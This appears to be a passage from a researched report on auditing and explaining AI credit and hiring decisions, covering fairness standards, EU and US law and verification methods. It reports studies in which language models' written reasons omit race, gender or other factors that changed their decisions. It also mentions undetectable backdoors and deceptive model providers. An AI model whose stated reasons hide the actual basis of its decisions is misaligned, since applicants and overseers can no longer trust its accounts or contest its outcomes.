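| Perfect prediction | 80 / 50 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Perfect prediction, adjusted to equal approvals | 65 / 65 | 19% / 0% | 0% / 30% |
| Imperfect prediction with equal error rates | 76 / 55 | 10% / 10% | 20% / 20% |

A lender that could predict every default correctly would still approve 80 people from group A and 50 from group B. To approve 65 from each group, it would have to refuse 15 people in group A who would repay and lend to 15 in group B who would default.

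Better software cannot remove the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, and f the share of defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is pt + (1 − p)f. If t and f are the same for both groups, the approval rates differ by

(p_A − p_B)(t − f)

In the last row of the table, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which matches the gap between 76 and 55. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t = f, meaning the lender approves defaulters as readily as good borrowers.

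A third standard, calibration, requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. It can also conflict with equal error rates. In the last row, 72 of the 76 approved applicants in group A repay (95 per cent), but only 45 of the 55 in group B do (82 per cent), so approval is a weaker sign of creditworthiness in group B. Obermeyer and colleagues note the growing recognition that a model cannot meet all such standards at once. They chose calibration because it fitted how hospitals used the scores. The algorithm was well calibrated for costs but badly calibrated for health, so the result still depended on which outcome was tested.

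Each standard has been criticized. Kusner and Loftus observe that equal selection rates make little sense for arrests for violent crime, because men commit more of it. Equal opportunity doesn't correct for existing differences in base rates between groups. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer disabled people can repay a loan, and a lender can meet this standard while carrying that disadvantage into its lending decisions. Someone therefore has to choose a standard and defend the choice.

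### Hiring decisions with race left out of the reasons

Anthropic's experiment with hints showed that a language model's written reasons can omit what influenced its answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the same happens when race or gender affects a hiring decision. They gave several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, real résumés, changing only the signals of race and gender, such as the name. They asked the models to decide whom to interview and explicitly told them not to discriminate.

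With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were small. They grew when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the diversity language from one company's description, which the researchers had suspected was the cause, made little difference.

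Neither a keyword search nor a review by another language model found any mention of race or gender in the written reasons. The researchers separately examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision, and found no acknowledgment of race or gender in any of them.

Removing names from the résumés did not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced them with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this result alone does not prove that the models inferred race.

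The repair, however, came from inside the models. Using a separate set of artificial examples, Karvonen and Marks subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, as in the simplest probes, and rescaled the result to get a direction u of length 1 for race and another for gender. They then shifted every activation v to a neutral midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averages 6 along u and the other 2, then b = 4. A candidate at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and a candidate at 2.5 moves up by 1.5, so both end up at 4 and the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them. The researchers applied this correction at every layer of four open models. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The correction also reduced the gap between colleges, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause. Scores on a general knowledge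 test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

This experiment supports both sides of the debate. It counts against relying on a model's own account of its decisions, but it also gives defenders of interpretability one of their better practical results, because changing the model's internals worked where instructions had failed. However, the researchers found the gap and confirmed the repair by comparing decisions, and they did not need a full explanation of how any model judged a candidate. The method requires white-box access, and they tested it only on race (Black and White candidates) and gender (male and female candidates), mostly without detailed job descriptions.

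### Findings from 2026

Field experiments find that human employers favour White applicants, so the direction of these gaps is hard to explain if models simply copy the past. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates with identical qualifications and different names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The models released between 2024 and April 2026 either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

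Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected a bias in the original data and then brought models closer to neutral. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it and included only one model from 2023. Still, an auditor cannot infer the direction of a model's bias from the history of discrimination. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier studies, most of which found a preference for women. In one, however, ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements, so the wording of the task may also matter.

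*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias by name in four models, including for Indian surnames associated with caste. But when a model chose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice. The models' decisions also often did not match their justifications. A system can therefore treat groups equally and still give unreliable reasons for its decisions.

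In all these experiments, researchers had to decide in advance which attributes to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. Software then produces two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and submits both to the model being tested. The method reports an attribute if it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the tested model cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

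The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, factors missing from the models' explanations shifted acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. On loans, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, approved applications that showed good English 4.8 percentage points more often, and formally written ones 4.4 points more often. Few people would have thought to test for these factors, although English proficiency could easily be a proxy for national origin. In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The same debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem in one answer and acceptable in the other.

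When Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by planting hidden biases in a model, the method found 85 per cent of them. It cannot find an attribute that neither a person nor the language model suggests. It also does not determine whether a factor is unfair, which the researchers leave to the user. The models' written reasons varied in how much they revealed. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5 per cent of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers and 6 per cent of GPT-4.1's, though some of Grok's answers mentioned it only to dismiss it as irrelevant.

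*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) makes the strongest recent argument for looking inside a model. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.13 per cent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 per cent of those with White names, a difference well within chance. A regulator who compared only these decisions would have found no sign of racial bias.

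Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until the last, where it almost disappeared. When the researchers added this difference at high strength to the middle-layer activations for approved applicants with White names, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Shifting the activations for refused applicants with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect. Activation differences between names from the same racial group were smaller, and adding them reversed far fewer decisions.

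This shows that the model retained information about race that could affect its decisions, but it doesn't show that the information did affect them. The difference was only about 1 per cent of the size of the activations, and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40. Still, equal approval rates under one set of instructions may not last if the lender changes the instructions or retrains the model. The gaps Karvonen and Marks found in realistic settings are a reason to take that risk seriously.

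Different interpretability tools also gave conflicting results. Sparse autoencoders found no feature for race in the model, either because information about race was spread over many features or because the autoencoders were too small. An auditor who relied on them could have reported that race played no role in the model. A lender with white-box access could apply Karvonen and Marks's correction as a precaution, but to know whether it worked, the lender would still have to compare approvals by group under the instructions it actually uses.

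## What do courts and regulators accept as an account of an AI decision?

A rejected applicant who suspects bias, a false entry in her file or a faulty network can complain to a regulator or sue. The kind of claim she brings determines whether anyone asks how the network reached its score.

### Which claims turn on the reason

A defendant's reasons do not matter under strict liability. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that US law applies it to badly designed products because manufacturers can inspect and test them, while consumers usually can't.

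In most discrimination claims, the plaintiff needs some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to offer an innocent explanation. In jury selection, employment and housing, however, statistics can be enough to shift that burden if they show that a process disproportionately excludes people of one race or gender. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 1989, in a case about the Danish company Danfoss. Employees could not tell how the company had set their individual pay, so if women showed that they earned less on average, the company had to prove that it did not discriminate.

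| What the applicant claims | What the court has to decide | What an explanation of the score adds |
|---|---|---|
| The lender used a false entry | Whether the entry is false and changed the decision | Evidence that the entry mattered, but not that it was false |
| The lender refused her because of her ethnicity | Whether ethnicity was a reason | Potentially the main evidence |
| The lender's rule excludes too many people in her group | How approval rates differ, and whether the lender can justify the rule | Nothing about the rates, some help with the justification |
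| The lender was careless | What a careful lender would have checked | Little |
| A defective product injured her | Whether the product was unsafe and caused the injury | Possibly a clue to the cause |

Even where the reason for a decision matters, the person complaining usually has to allege a specific mistake before the other side must explain itself. But she may need the explanation to find the mistake. A right to an explanation solves that problem if she can use it without first alleging a mistake.

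### The €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A lender may still make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the applicant explicitly consents, but it must then let the applicant put their case to a human and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether those words require an explanation of the individual decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that they do.

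An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency's explanation contradicted that decision. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The agency would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

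The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step counts as meaningful information, because an ordinary person can't follow them. However complex its system is, the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. It must also explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had sent her. According to the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person how far different data would have changed the result, could be an appropriate form of explanation.

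The words "actually applied" legally require a faithful explanation, so the lender cannot invent one. The lender can still choose among true explanations, because the judgment has no rule for which of a hundred counterfactuals to give. The Viennese court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it. The CJEU confirmed that she can check her own personal data but did not require the agency to enable her to recompute her score.

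Verification falls mainly to regulators and courts. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. A judge may therefore see the formula even if CK never does. This arrangement suits a black box fairly well, because an authority can hire an expert to test the model, which CK probably cannot do.

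Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could ask a loan officer to approve every refusal and then argue that a human had decided. The CJEU narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The agency is therefore still subject to Article 22 if the officer always follows the score, but the refusal may fall outside it if the officer really weighs each case.

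### What the AI Act will add

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. It applies when a deployer makes a decision that seriously affects someone and bases it on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. The affected person can then require the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

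Article 13 applies at an earlier stage and requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may fail. This information goes to the lender, not the applicant, but the lender will need it to give her a truthful answer.

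An amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since July 2026, delays the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring by more than a year, to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate start on 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk, so an applicant refused credit in December 2026 can hardly rely on it yet and has to use the GDPR.

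Neither article requires anyone to understand how a neural network works internally. A lender could meet Article 86 by stating that the score was decisive, that the cut-off was 36 per cent, and that her debts and recent changes of address raised her estimate most. The last statement would still come from a method such as SHAP, which leaves its user many choices.

### Product liability, where the reason does not matter

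The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that a company puts on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Suppose a woman with diabetes injects too much insulin on an AI app's advice and ends up in hospital. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the provider was careless. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the provider to present that evidence in a form people can understand, which may involve some explanation.

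The court must presume that the app was defective if the provider does not comply, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm.

Under a further presumption, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the woman to prove the defect or the causal link, she needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. Under the directive's preamble, she does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics to establish that difficulty. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

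Product liability therefore works as an outside control even if nobody learns why the model chose that dose. A court can still make the provider pay damages, and that risk gives the provider a reason to test the app before selling it. Liability also makes interpretability commercially useful, because a provider that understands its model has a better chance of rebutting the presumption.

None of this helps the refused loan applicant. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Under its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. Having to take a more expensive loan from another bank is a purely financial loss.

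A manufacturer also has a defence against liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict it. The defence might protect a company that unknowingly built into its product a component with an undetectable backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The injured person would then get no compensation from that company for the defect she had the least chance of proving.

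The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might also have helped the loan applicant. It covered claims based on fault, including some about discrimination. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so the rules for these claims still differ between member states.

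### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Stating only that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

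The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways of picking the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Or it can compare her with all applicants. Some invented numbers for a points table show what difference this makes:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
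|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 38 |
| Payment history | 30 | 41 | 44 |

She scored 4 points lower on income and 11 lower on payment history than applicants who just passed, so payment history comes first. Against all applicants, she is 18 points short on income and 14 on payment history, so income comes first. The commentary lets the lender choose the comparison group, the same choice that could change the main reason in a SHAP explanation. This may do little harm in practice, because a letter can list up to about four reasons before it becomes unhelpful under the commentary, so hers would probably mention both.

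For a neural network, the lender would have to estimate these figures with a method such as SHAP. The commentary accepts methods that produce substantially similar results, but it forbids leaving out a principal reason. When different methods give different attributions, it is hard to say what would count as leaving one out.

### Disparate impact after July 2026

In US law, a disparate impact claim alleges that a rule shuts out too many people in one group. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes the doctrine as a ban on practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The plaintiff does not have to show that anyone intended to discriminate.

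In the imperfect lending model with equal error rates, the lender approved 76 of 100 applicants from group A and 55 of 100 from group B, so group B's approval rate was 72 per cent of group A's. In 1978, US agencies issued a rule of thumb for employment that treated anything below 80 per cent as a warning sign. By that measure the lender would need to explain the gap, though it could point out that the model makes mistakes equally often in both groups. A plaintiff might answer that another model would serve the lender's purpose with a smaller gap. Obermeyer and colleagues produced that kind of evidence when they changed a hospital algorithm's target.

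Regulation B had included this standard, known as the "effects test", since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), removed the test and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center opposes the change and represents plaintiffs against it. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* presents the amendment as bringing the rules into line with the statute. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July.

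After the change, disparate impact still applies to residential mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the largest effects will be on credit cards, personal loans and car loans. On 29 October the National Urban League and a group of community developers asked a federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule, in what Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports is the second such lawsuit. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they may well decide for themselves what ECOA means.

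The change removed from federal credit law the test that is easier to apply to black-box models. An outsider with access to the decisions could have measured approval rates without understanding the model. ECOA still forbids a lender to refuse someone because of her race, but proving that requires evidence about the reasons for the refusal, which is hard to get from a neural network. Paired applications that differ only in a name can still reveal unequal treatment, but not an effect like the hospital algorithm's.

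### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case, Derek Mobley says that employers using screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and other applicants allege discrimination based on race, age and disability, which Workday denies. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

An early dispute was over whether Workday could be held responsible, since it is a provider and employs none of these people. Mobley argued that it acted as the employers' agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court let the claims go ahead on that basis in July 2024. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim together. It identified the critical issue as whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people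 over 40, and it treated the use of that system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single policy (Northern District of California, 2025).

President Trump had told federal agencies the month before to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The instruction does not bind private plaintiffs. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

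In the same ruling she dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint did not describe how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. HR Dive (2026) reports that the plaintiffs then amended the complaint to allege that the tools used gaps in employment and medical leave, which often accompany illnesses such as cancer. To avoid dismissal, a plaintiff may therefore need at least a plausible account of how a tool disadvantages people, before having any right to see the evidence that would confirm it. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June the judge also let claims under California law proceed.

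The plaintiffs have also asked to sue as a class, with a hearing due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that employers switch on and configure the tools and that their recruiters make the decisions. Workday also says that, for most of those 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over for the lawsuit contain no ages.

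Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or even identify protected characteristics. Yet a claim about age may now fail because the applicants' ages are missing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues foresaw this difficulty with unrecorded factors. The people who joined the claim know their own ages, but comparing success rates also requires the ages of the applicants who did better.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But the plaintiffs joined the case because they were unsuccessful, so one would expect similar reports about both groups of employers even if the feature made a difference. Testing whether it did would require comparing the rejection rates of all applicants to both groups.

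Most of what the plaintiffs lack is ordinary records of whom the software scored, how old those people were and what happened to them. The parties are not arguing about how to interpret a neural network.

### Who answers for the refused loan?

If the lender built the network and runs it, the lender has to answer. The position is more complicated if another company is involved:

| Rule | Who has to answer | What the applicant can get |
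|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The lender, or a scoring agency on whose score the lender draws strongly | Her data, an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and a chance to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86, probably from December 2027 | The lender | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Product Liability Directive | The provider, but not for purely financial loss | Nothing in this case |
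| ECOA, on reasons | The lender | The specific principal reasons |
| ECOA, on disparate impact | The lender, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading | A justification of the rule, if approval rates differ enough |

Under most of these rules, a provider that only sells software may have no direct duty to the applicant, even though it may be the only one with the evidence. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), argues that EU law increasingly makes clear who has the duty, but that the organisation with the duty often can't reconstruct the decision. Companies that connect an outside AI service to their own systems often log the inputs and outputs, but they may not log the model's version and configuration, the thresholds, or later processing that changed the result.

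Suppose the lender refused the applicant in May, the provider updated the network in July, and she asked for an explanation in September. The lender still has her application and the original score of 40 per cent. It runs the application again and gets 34 per cent, which is low enough to get her the loan. Explaining the new score would not explain the refusal in May. Under the CJEU's standard, the lender has to explain the procedure it actually applied, so it cannot comply if neither company kept the old version of the network.

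A lender that lacks the evidence has still breached its duty to explain, and a data protection authority can order it to comply or fine it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that US courts can draw inferences against a party that could have supplied the missing information, and can sometimes impose liability for unreasonable record-keeping. They add that a loan officer can often reconstruct her reasons when asked, even if unreliably, but nobody can do this for a network without the stored data.

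An adverse inference is fair to a lender that threw away its own records. It can also be justified against a lender whose provider refuses to share them, though this seems harsher, because the lender chose the provider. It could have insisted on access to old versions or bought from someone else, while the applicant could do neither. Holding the lender responsible also gives it a reason to demand that access next time. The AI Act's logging duties should eventually reduce the problem. Until then, the applicant may win because the evidence is missing and still never find out why the lender refused her.

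### Is a right to an explanation worth having?

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Few individuals have the time or expertise to use an explanation, and one person's explanation reveals little about harm to a group. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that organisations must meet whether or not anybody complains, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

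CK's experience supports them. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had to give her meaningful information or properly justify withholding it. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then found that the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new. More than five years after the ruling, the CJEU was still deciding what she was entitled to know about a €10 phone contract, and few people would persist that long.

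In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) find that the law uses reasons for four purposes: to improve decisions, to let people challenge them, to respect the people involved as agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Giving reasons can improve a judge's decisions because having to write them down makes her think more carefully and worry about her reputation, while a neural network produces the same score whether or not anybody will explain it later. They conclude that explanations of AI fail at the first three purposes or are unsuited to them, but do very well at the fourth. This worries them because an explanation that makes a decision easier to accept can also manipulate the person who receives it.

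Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' argument holds for the network but gives too little weight to the people at the lender, who choose the inputs, the target and the cut-off, knowing that refused applicants will receive reasons. A credit manager who would be embarrassed to give "you moved house twice" as a reason may leave that input out. The paper relies on legal analysis and does not measure how often managers do this.

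Their objection about challenging decisions is also hard to reconcile with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. CK could see that something was wrong without understanding an algorithm, because the agency had told her that her credit was very good and the phone company had refused her for bad credit. Because the agency had to put its account in writing, she had a statement that she could compare with the outcome and take to court.

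This suggests a more modest reason to keep the right to an explanation. Like a court's written reasons, an explanation commits the lender to an account that others can test. The applicant can also demand it on her own, without statistics about other borrowers and without first showing that anyone made a mistake.

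## What can be checked from outside without understanding the network?

The refused applicant can compare the lender's explanation only with her own file, but an auditor who can submit many applications and record the decisions can find out much more, even if nobody understands the network.

### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor takes applications from the lender's files, changes only the name on each, and counts it as a failure if the decision changes. She tries n applications and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, she can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The highest rate she cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

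(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. A lender that decides a million applications a year could still make up to 1,000 such failures a year. To put the rate below one in a million, the tester would need 3 million trials without a failure.

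Comparing approval rates takes a different calculation, because the observed gap between two groups varies by chance from sample to sample. With n people in each group and true approval rates p₁ and p₂, the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

SE = √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the auditor raises the alarm if the observed gap is larger than 1.96 SE. When the true rates are equal, this happens by chance in 5 per cent of samples. She also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of raising the alarm when the gap is real. On a bell curve, 80 per cent of results lie above the point 0.84 SE below the centre, so the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 SE. For approval rates of 50 and 45 per cent, this means

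0.05 = 2.8 × √[ (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / n ]

n = 2.8² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

She needs about 1,560 cases per group, or 3,120 in total. The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks. About 77 cases per group are enough to detect the gap between 76 and 55 per cent in the earlier lending example, but telling 50 from 49 per cent takes about 39,200 per group. A small lender may never have that many applicants from a minority. An auditor who makes many comparisons also has to allow for false alarms. If she makes 20 independent comparisons and the true rates are equal in all of them, she has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

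### Why clean tests do not cover unexpected inputs

Both calculations hold only if the test cases come from the same population as the applications the lender will decide. Suppose 1 applicant in 100,000 is paid in a foreign currency, and the network wrongly refuses all such people. A random sample of 3,000 has a 97 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the lender then advertises to cross-border workers, and applicants paid in a foreign currency rise to 1 in 10, the network will wrongly refuse at least 10 per cent of applicants, even though the auditor's limit of 0.1 per cent was correct for the old population.

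If no type of application becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can grow at most k-fold, so the limit becomes 3k/n. In the example, k is 10,000 and the limit is 1,000 per cent, which is uninformative. Somebody who deliberately looks for failures can submit the same rare input every time. No value of k covers this case, so clean tests cannot rule out adversarial examples or backdoors. Randomised smoothing covers untested inputs, but only those very close to a given application. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

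### Checking every decision against a rule

A lender can also check real decisions as it makes them. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) propose surrounding a black box with a "glass box" of explicit rules about what may go in and what may come out. People first translate a value such as fairness into norms, and the norms into requirements that a computer can check. Software then checks the inputs and outputs against these requirements, without access to the network.

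Their example is a bank that decides on mortgages. One norm is that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30 per cent of the customer's expected income:

payment / income < 0.30 → approve

A couple who earn €4,000 a month might want a mortgage that costs €1,150 a month, or 29 per cent of their income. If the network refuses them, the software flags the refusal immediately, whatever caused it. The rule only limits refusals, so the bank may still lend to a rich customer whose payments exceed 30 per cent of income.

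A second norm protects privacy by letting the bank ask only for information that customers already give the tax agency. It can conflict with the first. If the couple are expecting a child and plan to work part-time, their income may drop to €3,000, and the payments would then take 38 per cent of it, but the privacy norm lets them keep both the expected child and their work plans from the bank.

A rule that comparable customers must get the same decision is harder to write. As an illustration, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest treating customers as comparable if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes differ by no more than $100, and their loans differ by no more than $5,000. Taken literally, this rules out any income cut-off. A bank that approves people who earn $3,000 and refuses people who earn $2,950 treats comparable customers differently, and lowering the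 cut-off to $2,900 creates the same problem there. The software would have to allow some violations, and someone would have to decide how many.

Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that rules can be too strict or too loose. For example, if a rule caps mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, the bank can't charge any interest when that rate falls to zero. Comparing each decision with all earlier ones is also slow, because the software first has to work out which customers are similar. They describe the approach but don't test it on a working system, so its practical drawbacks haven't been measured.

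A rule check also misses anything its rules don't cover. If the refused applicant's payments would take 35 per cent of her income, the 30 per cent rule does not apply to her. If her file understates her income, the software applies the rule to the wrong figure. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* proposes an explicit reasoning layer, but raises the related problem of who should specify it and on what authority. Mistakes in such a layer spread unnoticed through the rest of the system, and an orderly record of each step may lead institutions to trust the result too much. The glass box has the same weakness, but people can read and dispute a 30 per cent rule.

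### Proving which model the lender used

Even if the lender publishes its rule, the applicant may wonder whether the lender followed it in her case or singled her out. She wants what Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call procedural regularity, which means that the organisation announces its rules and applies them consistently in every case. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. In machine learning, the code contains the learning method but not the rule learned from the data.

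Organizations also have good reasons for secrecy. A lender has trade secrets and customers' private data to protect, and a tax authority does not want cheats to learn which returns it will examine. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes the same conflict for regulators, whose tools may stop working once disclosed.

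Cryptography allows an organisation to prove regularity without disclosure. The method resembles the scheme of Yadav and colleagues for LIME, but here the proof covers the decision itself. Before it accepts any applications, the lender chooses a random number r and publishes a commitment:

c = H(θ, r)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. In practice nobody can recover the data from the string or find different data that produce the same one. With each score y, the lender sends a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a θ and an r for which

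H(θ, r) = c and f(x; θ) = y

The applicant's software checks the proof against her own application x, and she learns nothing about the parameters beyond what the score reveals. If the provider updates the network in July, the old commitment no longer matches it, and the lender has to publish a new one. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes how such commitments and proofs can form a log that lets the public verify that an organisation made all its decisions under the same policy.

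Kroll and colleagues concede that an organisation can apply a bad policy with perfect regularity. Their techniques can also prove some substantive properties, such as that a credit model does not use race, though it might still use proxies for race. The proof does not show that the information in the input x is true. In a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll describes cryptography as a source of evidence for the political, legal or social process that does the overseeing.

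Later work extends the proofs to fairness. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 method for proving that a provider trained decision trees fairly, a 2024 method for auditing without revealing the data or the model, and a 2025 method for certifying fairness on the data a system receives in use. According to the paper, such methods typically require the provider's active cooperation and may need a lot of extra computing.

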